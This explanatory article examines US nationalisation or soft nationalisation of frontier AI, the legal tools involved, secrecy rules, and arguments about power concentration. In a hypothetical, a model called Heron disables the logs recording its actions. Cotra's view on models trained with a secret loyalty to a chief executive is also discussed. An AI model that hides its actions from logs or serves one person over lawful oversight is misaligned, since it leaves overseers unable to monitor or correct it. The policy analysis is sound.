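# Concentration of power and loss of public transparency under wartime-style or nationalised AI programmes

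## What counts as a wartime-style or nationalised AI programme

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and decide what to train, when to release it and what customers may do with it. A nationalised AI programme would move some or all of those decisions to the state. Nationalisation means bringing privately controlled assets under public authority, through ownership or compulsory government operation. A government can also gain much of the same control without a takeover, through contracts, licences, access rules or shareholdings. Writers on AI policy call this soft nationalisation.

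The phrase "wartime-style" describes how a government runs a programme, regardless of who owns it. Officials treat the work as an emergency, give it priority for money and equipment, and limit what outsiders may know. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Private firms did much of that work under contract, so a programme can be wartime-style without public ownership. A state-owned laboratory can also publish its results, as a university does.

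Governments still take over private firms in peacetime. Mulder (2026) found in *The New Wave of Nationalization* that they are doing so at the fastest pace in 50 years. He estimated that the assets involved between 2016 and 2026 were worth $239 billion to $544 billion, depending on disputed valuations. The methods include confiscation, purchase with compensation, and forced sales between private owners, and some takeovers were temporary.

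### Six forms of state control

State control of frontier AI comes in degrees. The table describes the typical version of six forms, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | Who decides on training | Who decides on release | Who decides on use | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | The company | The company | The agency, within the contract's terms | Both parties; the public learns what the company or agency publishes |
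| Early access | The company | The company, after officials have tested the model | The company and its customers | Officials first, the public at release |
| Release controls | The company | Officials can delay, narrow or forbid it | Officials can exclude some users | The company and officials; the public may see only the result |
| Equity stake | The company's board, with whatever votes the state holds | The board | The board | Directors and shareholders; the public too, if the company is listed |
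| Compulsory operation | A manager who answers to the government | The same manager | The government | Officials and the firm's staff |
| Single government project | The project's head and the officials above | The same people | The government | Staff and overseers; only cleared ones if the work is secret |

Under a purchase contract, the government is a customer, and a company can refuse its terms at the risk of losing its business. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unconditional military use of its Claude models. President Trump then directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, as Business Today reported in *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026).

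Early access also lets officials test a model before customers get it. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a voluntary arrangement of this kind. *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026) described the order as a measure for cybersecurity and secure deployment.

Release controls let officials hold back a launch or limit it to chosen users. A company may also restrict a release itself, as Anthropic did when it offered its Mythos model only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats such a decision as conceding the central premise of state control, that some capabilities matter too much for an ordinary product launch. The company concedes less than this suggests, because it can lift its own restriction whenever it likes, which it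 could not do under a government release control.

Equity stakes are hard to place on the scale. A state with a tenth of the shares and no board seat has less control than an official who can block a release, but a single "golden share" can carry a veto over major decisions. According to Mulder, the US government has already taken a dominant stake in the only domestic rare earth producer. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* mentions proposals for the federal government to seize some of the AI companies' stock for a sovereign wealth fund. Such a fund could spread the profits more widely without changing who makes decisions about training and release.

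Under compulsory operation, the government puts its own manager in charge of a firm that shareholders may still own, as the United States did with its railways in the First World War. The owners keep a financial claim on the firm but can no longer refuse the government's decisions.

In a single project, only one organisation in a country or alliance trains the most capable models. It also holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide unilaterally. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. Their scenario combines a single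 project with the aim of global dominance, but a government could run a single project for defence alone, or race for dominance through several competing contractors. Barnett and Scher say a national project would offer central safeguards and reduce the spread of dangerous capabilities. They rate its risk of locking in a harmful political order as high, compared with medium for lightly regulated private development. These ratings are based on their own judgement, not on measurement.

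### Why control may come piecemeal

Cheng and Katzke, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that the US government was unlikely to merge every leading laboratory into a new Manhattan Project in a single takeover, as much early writing on nationalised AI had imagined. They assume that private American companies lead the field and that advanced AI will affect the balance of military power. US governments have long prioritised technological superiority, so they will want control over whatever parts of AI affect national security.

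Cheng and Katzke think full government ownership would be a poor way to control AI companies. American policymakers tend to believe that competition between firms produced the country's lead in AI, and would fear losing it. Several of the companies were worth more than $1 trillion in 2024 and had tied their frontier laboratories closely to the rest of their business, so a seizure would meet heavy resistance from investors and in the courts. Narrower measures could satisfy most security concerns with fewer drawbacks.

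They list thirteen groups of such measures. Some are mild, such as stationing government inspectors in a laboratory, as the US nuclear regulator does at power stations. Others would give officials board seats, the power to approve large training runs, or a say in which customers a company may serve. In one hypothetical scenario, news of Chinese progress on autonomous weapons leads Washington to require security clearances for key researchers, restrict the export of research, appoint directors and issue permits for advanced chips, without buying any company. They reserve full acquisition for an extreme case, in which a biotech start-up's AI system makes it easy to design bioweapons.

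Critics reply that these obstacles apply in normal politics. A government that came to believe superintelligence was close and dangerous might quickly find the money and legal authority. Cheng argued that even then a government would mostly want control over particular uses, and that ownership might add little to that control. This seems right about what officials need, but it is a less reliable guide to what they would do in a panic.

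Another objection is that the term "soft nationalisation" is uninformative if it covers ordinary inspections and reporting duties, which most industries have. The term is useful only where officials gain a say in decisions about training, release or use that the company would otherwise make alone.

US policy in 2026 has so far been piecemeal. A presidential memo in June called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In late September the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

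### The main legal tools

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its best-established power is to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Broader language lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make a company accept a contract. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, found these broader powers largely untested. The government has a fair argument that it could demand an existing model without the company's usage restrictions. An order to retrain the model looks more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. An expert quoted in the Air Force Times article *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said either demand would be unprecedented. A company may still give in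 to a threat, because it cannot be sure of winning in court.

The Act does not authorise outright seizure today. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes. Most of the surviving powers are temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding act, moved their expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported the act's signing. A House bill would renew the powers for five years and limit the priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

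Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by confidential letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is doubtful that letting a foreign national query a model over the internet counts as an export.

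Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The US Constitution requires just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. Schneier recalls that there was talk of trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares in June 2026. The price would therefore be a serious obstacle to taking either company this way.

### Classification and freedom of information

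Classification, the legal marking of information as secret, controls knowledge more than property. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that presidents have set most of the rules by executive order. A later president can rewrite such an order without a vote in Congress. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) established three levels. Officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

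Information can be classified only if the government owns it, produced or commissioned it, or controls it. A company's self-funded research therefore normally falls outside the classification system, though a contract or a takeover can bring it in. If a contractor produces something that seems to need classifying, it must protect the material and pass it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

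A person needs a clearance to read classified material. A clearance is an official finding that someone is trustworthy, normally made after a background investigation. The person must also need to know the particular information for official work, so a clearance alone doesn't entitle an engineer to browse classified material. Managers can restrict access further by compartmentalising a project so that each participant sees only their own part of the work.

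The order also limits secrecy. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. They must set a date for declassification, usually within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. People with authorised access may challenge a classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Most of this oversight is internal, though, and outsiders who suspect abuse have to request documents without knowing what they contain.

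The usual way to request US government records is through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if it refuses. The Act does not cover private companies, so nobody can use it today to demand test results from OpenAI itself. Moving a laboratory into a federal agency would, in principle, open its files to requests, but the agency could withhold records under nine exemptions, three of which matter most for a security programme.

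Exemption 1 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Judges may inspect the documents, but they usually defer to the agency about the likely harm of disclosure. Officials can even classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part and they decide document by document. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute specifically shields, whether or not it is classified. Exemption 5 covers memos within and between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, including advice and drafts that precede a decision. In an AI programme, an agency might cite Exemption 1 to withhold details of a model's cyberattack capabilities and Exemption 3 to withhold a company's export licence application. A memo in which staff advised against deployment could fall under Exemption 5.

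### Concentration of power and secrecy are separate effects

Concentration of power means that fewer independent people or bodies can decide how advanced AI is used, refuse to take part, or expose what is happening. Public transparency is what people outside both the programme and government can learn and check, so briefing more officials does not increase it.

Concentrated power and secrecy can occur separately. The US president's authority to order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent is public knowledge. By contrast, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for national security surveillance, works mostly in secret, but its judges can refuse those requests. An AI programme could follow either pattern. Congress could create a single laboratory by public statute, publish its safety tests and put one official in command of it. Or a classified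 programme could need the agreement of two departments and a judge before using a model on people inside the country.

Concentration of power and loss of public transparency reinforce each other. A superior can quietly replace an official who refuses a secret order, and a legislator who objects cannot easily win public support with facts the public is not allowed to hear. The remedies still differ, because a government could publish test results without adding a second decision-maker, or add one who tells the public nothing.

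### One model under two arrangements

Suppose a model called Heron can find and exploit flaws in software. An official orders staff to use it to break into the phones of an opposition politician's aides. In the same month, an engineer discovers that Heron sometimes switches off the logs that record its actions.

Under a purchase contract, the company could refuse the order if the contract's terms forbade domestic spying, and could cut off access if Heron ran on the company's servers. If the agency ran a copy on a closed network, the company might never hear of the order, and it would be up to the agency's own staff and lawyers to refuse. If the company refused, the agency could try a rival supplier, which could also refuse. The company could publish the logging fault, though it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. An outside researcher who found the same fault in the commercial version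 could publish it without asking anyone. An employee who published it might break a confidentiality agreement and be sued.

A classified single project has no outside supplier that could refuse the order. Engineers and officials could decline it, but their managers could replace them or seek to have their clearances withdrawn, and compartmentalisation might keep most staff from learning whose phones were involved. The engineer could report the logging fault to superiors, an inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances. Committee members could press for a repair or delay funding, but congressional secrecy rules would stop them from publishing the details. No outside researcher would have a copy of Heron to test, and an engineer who went to a newspaper would risk prison. If the law required a judge's approval before anyone used Heron inside the country, the judge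 could stop the phone hacking, but the public would still not know about the logs.

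## The case for state control: national security and public ownership

Two groups want the American state to take more control of frontier AI, for different reasons. People who worry about national security expect AI to become the decisive military technology and want the government to guard and command it. Advocates of public ownership object to a few rich people deciding the future of work, and want the public to own stock, have votes and receive a share of the profits. A government could satisfy either group without satisfying the other.

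### Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known security argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore groups superintelligence with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but no government would let a start-up develop an atomic bomb on its own.

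Much of his case is that governments face stronger checks than AI companies would. He expects AI systems to have replaced most of a company's staff by then, so a chief executive could attempt a coup without needing employees to cooperate. Governments answer to courts and legislatures, and generals can refuse illegal orders. These checks have lasted for more than two hundred years. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested. He apparently means OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and took him back within days.

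This argument is weaker for a government that has automated its own staff, because the long record of constitutional government comes from institutions that people had to run. A general's refusal matters because a president needs generals. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and analysts, a president might need human cooperation as little as the chief executive in Aschenbrenner's example.

Aschenbrenner also doubts that companies would slow down for safety, because competition would push at least some of them to skip precautions. A project with a clear lead, however, could use part of that lead to delay a risky training run. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation was changing every week and officials had to act on ambiguous data. He isn't confident that a government project would handle this well, but the alternative looks worse to him.

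His last reason concerns other countries. He wants the United States and its allies to pool their scientists and chips, much as Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. The alliance would then offer other states the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects.

Aschenbrenner expects a single project, though the state would not necessarily own it. The leading companies might merge their efforts "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Private firms could return to civilian products once the dangerous period had passed. He points out that this would give private firms an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since American firms make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess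 a finished one.

He gives less attention to oversight. Most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he advises against repeating that. He suggests the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials, and he expects Congress to be involved because the project would need trillions of dollars. Beyond this, he says hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. This is a major omission, because the main appeal of his argument is a safer chain of command.

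### The forecast for 2027 or 2028

Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that a government project is coming, whether or not it turns out well. He compares this to the American response to Covid-19. In early March 2020 many officials were still dismissing the danger, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted trillions of dollars. He expects the government to respond to AI just as suddenly after a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the laboratories could have the same effect. On his timeline, the project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence would follow by 2030.

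By December 2026 that period had only just begun. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of the predictions, Dubach found no merger of the laboratories, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act to start a project. Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos because of its hacking ability, and the model was already close to one of the predicted shocks. Washington responded with voluntary testing and export controls, and left the companies separate. This is evidence against Aschenbrenner's view of how fear leads to policy, although his deadline is still two years away.

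Some people in the industry take nationalisation seriously. In March 2026 Altman said it had long seemed to him that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (AGI) were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Futurism quoted him as adding that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". AGI is an AI system that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive work.

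The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, had already recommended in its 2024 annual report that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observed soon afterwards that such ideas were gaining influence but had done little to change military or industrial policy. Most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to build one particular system.

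### Guarding the model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished system without paying for the research or the training. Aschenbrenner thinks this danger alone nearly justifies a government project. He argues that if China's intelligence service made the weights its top target, no private company could protect them without help from American intelligence agencies. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, and limits on their freedom to leave. The government would also have to defend the data centres against physical attack.

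Katzke and Futerman draw on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, to warn that sophisticated states may be able to steal critical data despite stringent security, and so close a technological gap cheaply. They are less hopeful than Aschenbrenner that a government could prevent this. Bribery, blackmail and ideology work on public employees too, and Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project. Harsh security might drive away talented researchers. Gathering the work in a few guarded places would also let an enemy destroy more of it in one attack.

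Foreign parts are a further weakness. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warned that a national project built from existing components could bring Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices into its data centres. Most AI chips are fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, whoever owns the project that uses them, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

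The danger of theft is a good reason for governments to help AI companies with security, but they can do so without taking control. Intelligence agencies could vet staff and guard buildings while a company kept deciding what to train and whom to serve. Even so, the public would probably learn less, because researchers working under such rules could not publish or speak freely. Officials who control the vetting would also gain some say over whom the company employs.

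### A company could become too powerful by itself

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra challenges the idea that private development is safer because it leaves power dispersed. She starts from the premise that people will probably need AI to protect themselves against AI. Software companies already use it to find and patch flaws that other models could exploit. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and armies to defend against other armies' AI.

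Today this dependence is tolerable because customers can switch suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability. But if AI systems took over AI research and greatly accelerated it, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. If research became ten times faster, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

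At that point, no other AI might be good enough to protect anyone from the leading company's. The police and the armed forces would depend on that one company, and they could be using a model it had trained to obey its chief executive rather than the lawful chain of command. A hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group is called a secret loyalty. The company could also keep its best model for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

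Cotra considers this a plausible outcome if progress is very fast. With slower progress, competitors would have time to catch up. Keeping several companies level with each other might help, but she thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time for safety work. She prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that outsiders could defend themselves with the same tools. Companies would also have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this.

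Both measures require an outside party to check compliance, but not public ownership. Cotra's argument removes one reason to trust private control, but it does not show that the same model would be safer under a president's control. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, two AI governance researchers, argue that merging the companies into one project would concentrate power further.

### The race argument and *The Manhattan Trap*

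The argument for racing China assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed opponent. It also assumes that states understand this and put their own survival first. If both assumptions hold, neither the United States nor China can risk letting the other finish first.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might reason. In it, American officials believe that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. If they hold back, they believe there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider equally bad whether China keeps control or loses it. On these figures, the United States should build it, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than 20%.

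Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else follows. A superintelligence that could defeat nuclear powers would threaten China's and Russia's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which protects them now. Either country might then judge it safer to attack American data centres, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, than to wait for the project to be finished. The better the United States guarded its model weights against theft, the stronger this motive would become, because a rival that could not steal the technology would have to stop the project instead.

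They find only three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing. It might keep its progress secret, which seems unlikely because the project would need a lot of electricity, chips and researchers, which others can watch. Or its rivals might believe that they could still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has the spare time for safety that a lead was supposed to provide.

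If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a loss of control is also more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states could match each step, and no one would gain an overwhelming lead. The advantage would therefore have to come from a sudden jump, perhaps because AI systems were improving their own successors. Methods of control that worked before the jump might fail after it, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. If control did hold, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its enemies.

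Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the difference with invented scores. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table reverses the last two numbers, but their explanation requires this order.)

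If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back scores higher whenever *p* is greater than one-ninth, so a state would need only about 11% confidence that its rival will hold back.

The result depends heavily on the score of 2 for a state that races alone. If officials scored racing alone at 9, they would need more than 50% confidence, and if they scored it above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner thinks a democratic coalition could win, keep control and manage the aftermath, which amounts to a high score. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would probably face a war, an uncontrollable system or the end of its own democracy. Game theory cannot settle this disagreement, which is mainly about these dangers.

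The paper proposes an international agreement with inspections. It argues that inspections would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. This is the least convincing part of the paper, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell general-purpose models to ordinary customers and train them in commercial data centres.

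Other researchers have since developed the case for restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warned that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. These arguments undermine the claim that the United States must have a government project to beat China, but they do not rule out one built for defence or safety.

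### Proposals for a public stake in 2026

Supporters of public ownership are less concerned with winning an AI race. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office argued that AI companies had built their products on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and be able to slow the technology down.

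The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund. According to a summary of the bill, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, and smaller companies would owe it when they reached that size. Businesses with other activities, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate those activities from AI.

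The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, pointed out that the companies would pay with new shares. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more to the fund, the fund would own a third of the company. To give the public half, as Sanders promises, the company would have to issue 100. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent a smaller part of the company.

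Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, initially about $350 billion, or a little more than $1,000 for every American. But several of these companies were losing money. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cited a projected loss of $14 billion for OpenAI in 2026. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would need to sell shares to cover the payments. Selling 5% of its holding every year would reduce a 50% stake, and the public's voting power with it, to about 30% within a decade.

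President Trump favoured a looser "partnership". He told reporters in June that Americans could benefit from the companies' success and would like AI better as a result (Nusca, 2026, *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for the plan existed.

Altman had been promoting a government stake before either politician spoke publicly. According to Lichtenberg, he had privately pitched government ownership to administration officials, and in April he outlined a public wealth fund. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that he also asked Sanders for a meeting. By July he was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

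A company might offer the government stock out of self-interest. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that AI companies expect to gain more from favourable policy than they would lose in stock, because the government would want to protect its investment. (The co-author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the companies' energy use and build publicly run AI models.

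The journalist Spencer Ackerman wanted to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of untrustworthy oligarchs. He complained that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, and so cannot tell whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to inflate share prices. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he insisted that the owners should get no compensation and proposed using the Defense Production Act to take control. Because that Act no longer allows seizure, his plan would need new legislation, and taking the companies without compensation would still face a serious constitutional challenge.

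He is right that the public knows little about private laboratories. Confiscating them would not by itself change that, because the government could then classify their research.

### Stakes taken by December 2026

There was no public report by early December 2026 that the federal government had acquired shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or another frontier laboratory. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described only an offer. In July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not begun talks. Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

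The government had bought into many other businesses by then, including the chipmaker Intel. *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) found that no agency published an official list and that observers disagreed about the total. In June, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had counted about 20. The number has probably grown, but anyone who wants to know what the government owns has to piece it together from separate announcements.

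### What a stake would and would not change

Shares can give the public votes, board seats, information and influence over how a company's models are used. The proposals differ in how much of each they would provide.

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. With exactly half of the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders but could not pass one alone. Shareholders usually elect directors and approve mergers but don't vote on training runs or model launches, so the commission would influence those mostly through the board. In his opinion article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each company's board, but the bill's summary mentions no board seats. Altman's 5% would give the state few votes unless the shares carried special rights.

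Public ownership would improve disclosure less than its name suggests. Directors learn a company's secrets but normally have to keep them. The only reporting duty in the summary of Sanders's bill is a tax rule that would require customers who buy more than $25 million of AI services to tell the Internal Revenue Service. The summary includes no requirement for companies to publish their safety tests or explain how the government uses their models. Congress could add such a requirement to the bill, or impose it on companies without buying any shares.

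Ordinary shares would not give the government control of a model either. When the Pentagon demanded unconditional military use of Claude, the dispute was over contract terms, which a shareholder cannot rewrite alone. A commission charged with protecting public safety might have supported Anthropic's refusal, and public ownership would then have added an independent check on the Pentagon's demand. If the commissioners had instead sided with the president and pressed the directors to give in, public ownership would have made it harder for Anthropic to refuse.

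A golden share can give more direct control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the government's stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel. The Trump administration used it to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar share in an AI company could let officials forbid a release or keep a service running.

### The objections of Sacks and Thierer

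David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, opposed Sanders's plan and nationalisation in general, which he said would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Many conservatives fear that a central bank digital currency would let officials monitor and control spending. Nusca reported that Sacks told them to worry more about a "central government AI", which would give officials greater power over information, decisions and behaviour. Sacks had some sympathy with the public's anger, and said he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had talked up the dangers of their own products.

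His warning fits a single government project better than it fits a fund with shares in several competitors. Under Sanders's bill, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would remain separate companies with separate models, but they would share a powerful owner. A president who influenced four of the seven commissioners could put pressure on every leading laboratory at once, and users who disliked the results would have fewer independent models to turn to.

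The bill addresses part of this problem. The president would have to choose commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. The members would include specialists in AI safety, privacy and labour, and would follow strict rules on conflicts of interest. These provisions would make it harder to fill the commission with loyalists. Whether the president could dismiss members who resisted matters at least as much, but the summary does not cover it.

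Thierer's objections are about cronyism and capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares until the late 1970s. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform the board, found it so devoted to protecting the airlines that he worked to abolish it. With AI, Thierer expects companies to compete for political favour and use government protection to keep out new rivals. A government that owned half of OpenAI would have a financial reason to help it do this.

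The airline example is good evidence of capture, but the board regulated airlines and did not own them, so the example is as much an argument against strict licensing as against public shares. Thierer accepts this and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. Public ownership under Sanders's bill would add a conflict of interest. The commission would have to protect workers and the public while managing a fund whose annual payments rose with the companies' share prices, so delaying a dangerous model could reduce everyone's payment.

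He also fears for free speech, because officials with a stake in a chatbot could press its developer to change what it tells people about politics. He mentions threats by Brendan Carr, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and a talk-show host's comments about Trump. Carr needed no shares to make those threats, but a stake would give officials another, less visible way to apply pressure, since a conversation with a director leaves less of a record than a licensing case.

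In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) respond to critics of public stakes by arguing that the important question is whether citizens get any say over companies that are remaking work and public debate. They call China the extreme example of state capitalism and say that almost every other country in Europe and Asia has adopted a milder version, in which public bodies own part or all of firms such as Volkswagen and Renault. They fault the Trump administration for acquiring shares with almost no public debate. When the administration took 10% of Intel, it offered little justification beyond national security and a better return for taxpayers.

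The comparison with carmakers counters the claim that public shares lead inevitably to state socialism. It is less reassuring about speech, because AI systems, unlike cars, answer questions about politics. It also holds only if governments use their shares with restraint. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reported that progressives were already considering how to use the government's stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election.

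Some socialists also worry about who would be in charge. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warned that elites could keep control of AI under public ownership, and described workers whose jobs are at risk as possibly AI's largest stakeholders. On this view, the seven commissioners would not be enough, because the people most affected by their decisions would have no direct vote on them.

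## The argument that a single government programme concentrates power

A single government project would end the competition between AI companies. Other measures, such as guarding the companies against spies or taking half their shares, can leave several of them training rival models. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines the consequences of having a single project. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods.

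Davidson and Hadshar use "centralising" to mean merging all the existing AGI projects or shutting down every project except the leader. Either would need a lot of government involvement, though the state might not formally own the resulting project. They use "western" mostly to mean American, because they doubt that any developer outside the United States and China could build AGI in time to matter. They count Google DeepMind, based in London, as effectively American because most of its data centres are in the United States.

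Some supporters of a merger accept that it would concentrate power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project between private companies, the United States and its allies, which could eventually absorb every other large developer. The paper describes the change as going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" and weighs this concentration against better security, safety and legitimacy.

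### How a merger would concentrate power

If four equally large developers merged, the head of the new organisation would control four times as much computing power as the head of any one of them does now, and no western competitor would have nearly as much.

A single programme would also remove the outsiders best able to spot wrongdoing. Engineers at a competing laboratory understand how a frontier model works, can test the versions their rival sells, and have a commercial reason to publicise what they find. A university researcher or a congressional aide may be just as suspicious, but usually has less expertise and computing power. Companies also compete on safety, and on assurances that their models serve society and not just the developer. A project with no competitors would have less reason to offer such assurances.

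Competition gives companies a strong reason to sell good models widely and cheaply, so Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to give the public less access. The systems they have in mind are far more capable than today's chatbots and could greatly increase what a person or business can do. People without access would lose power relative to the project even if nobody took anything away from them.

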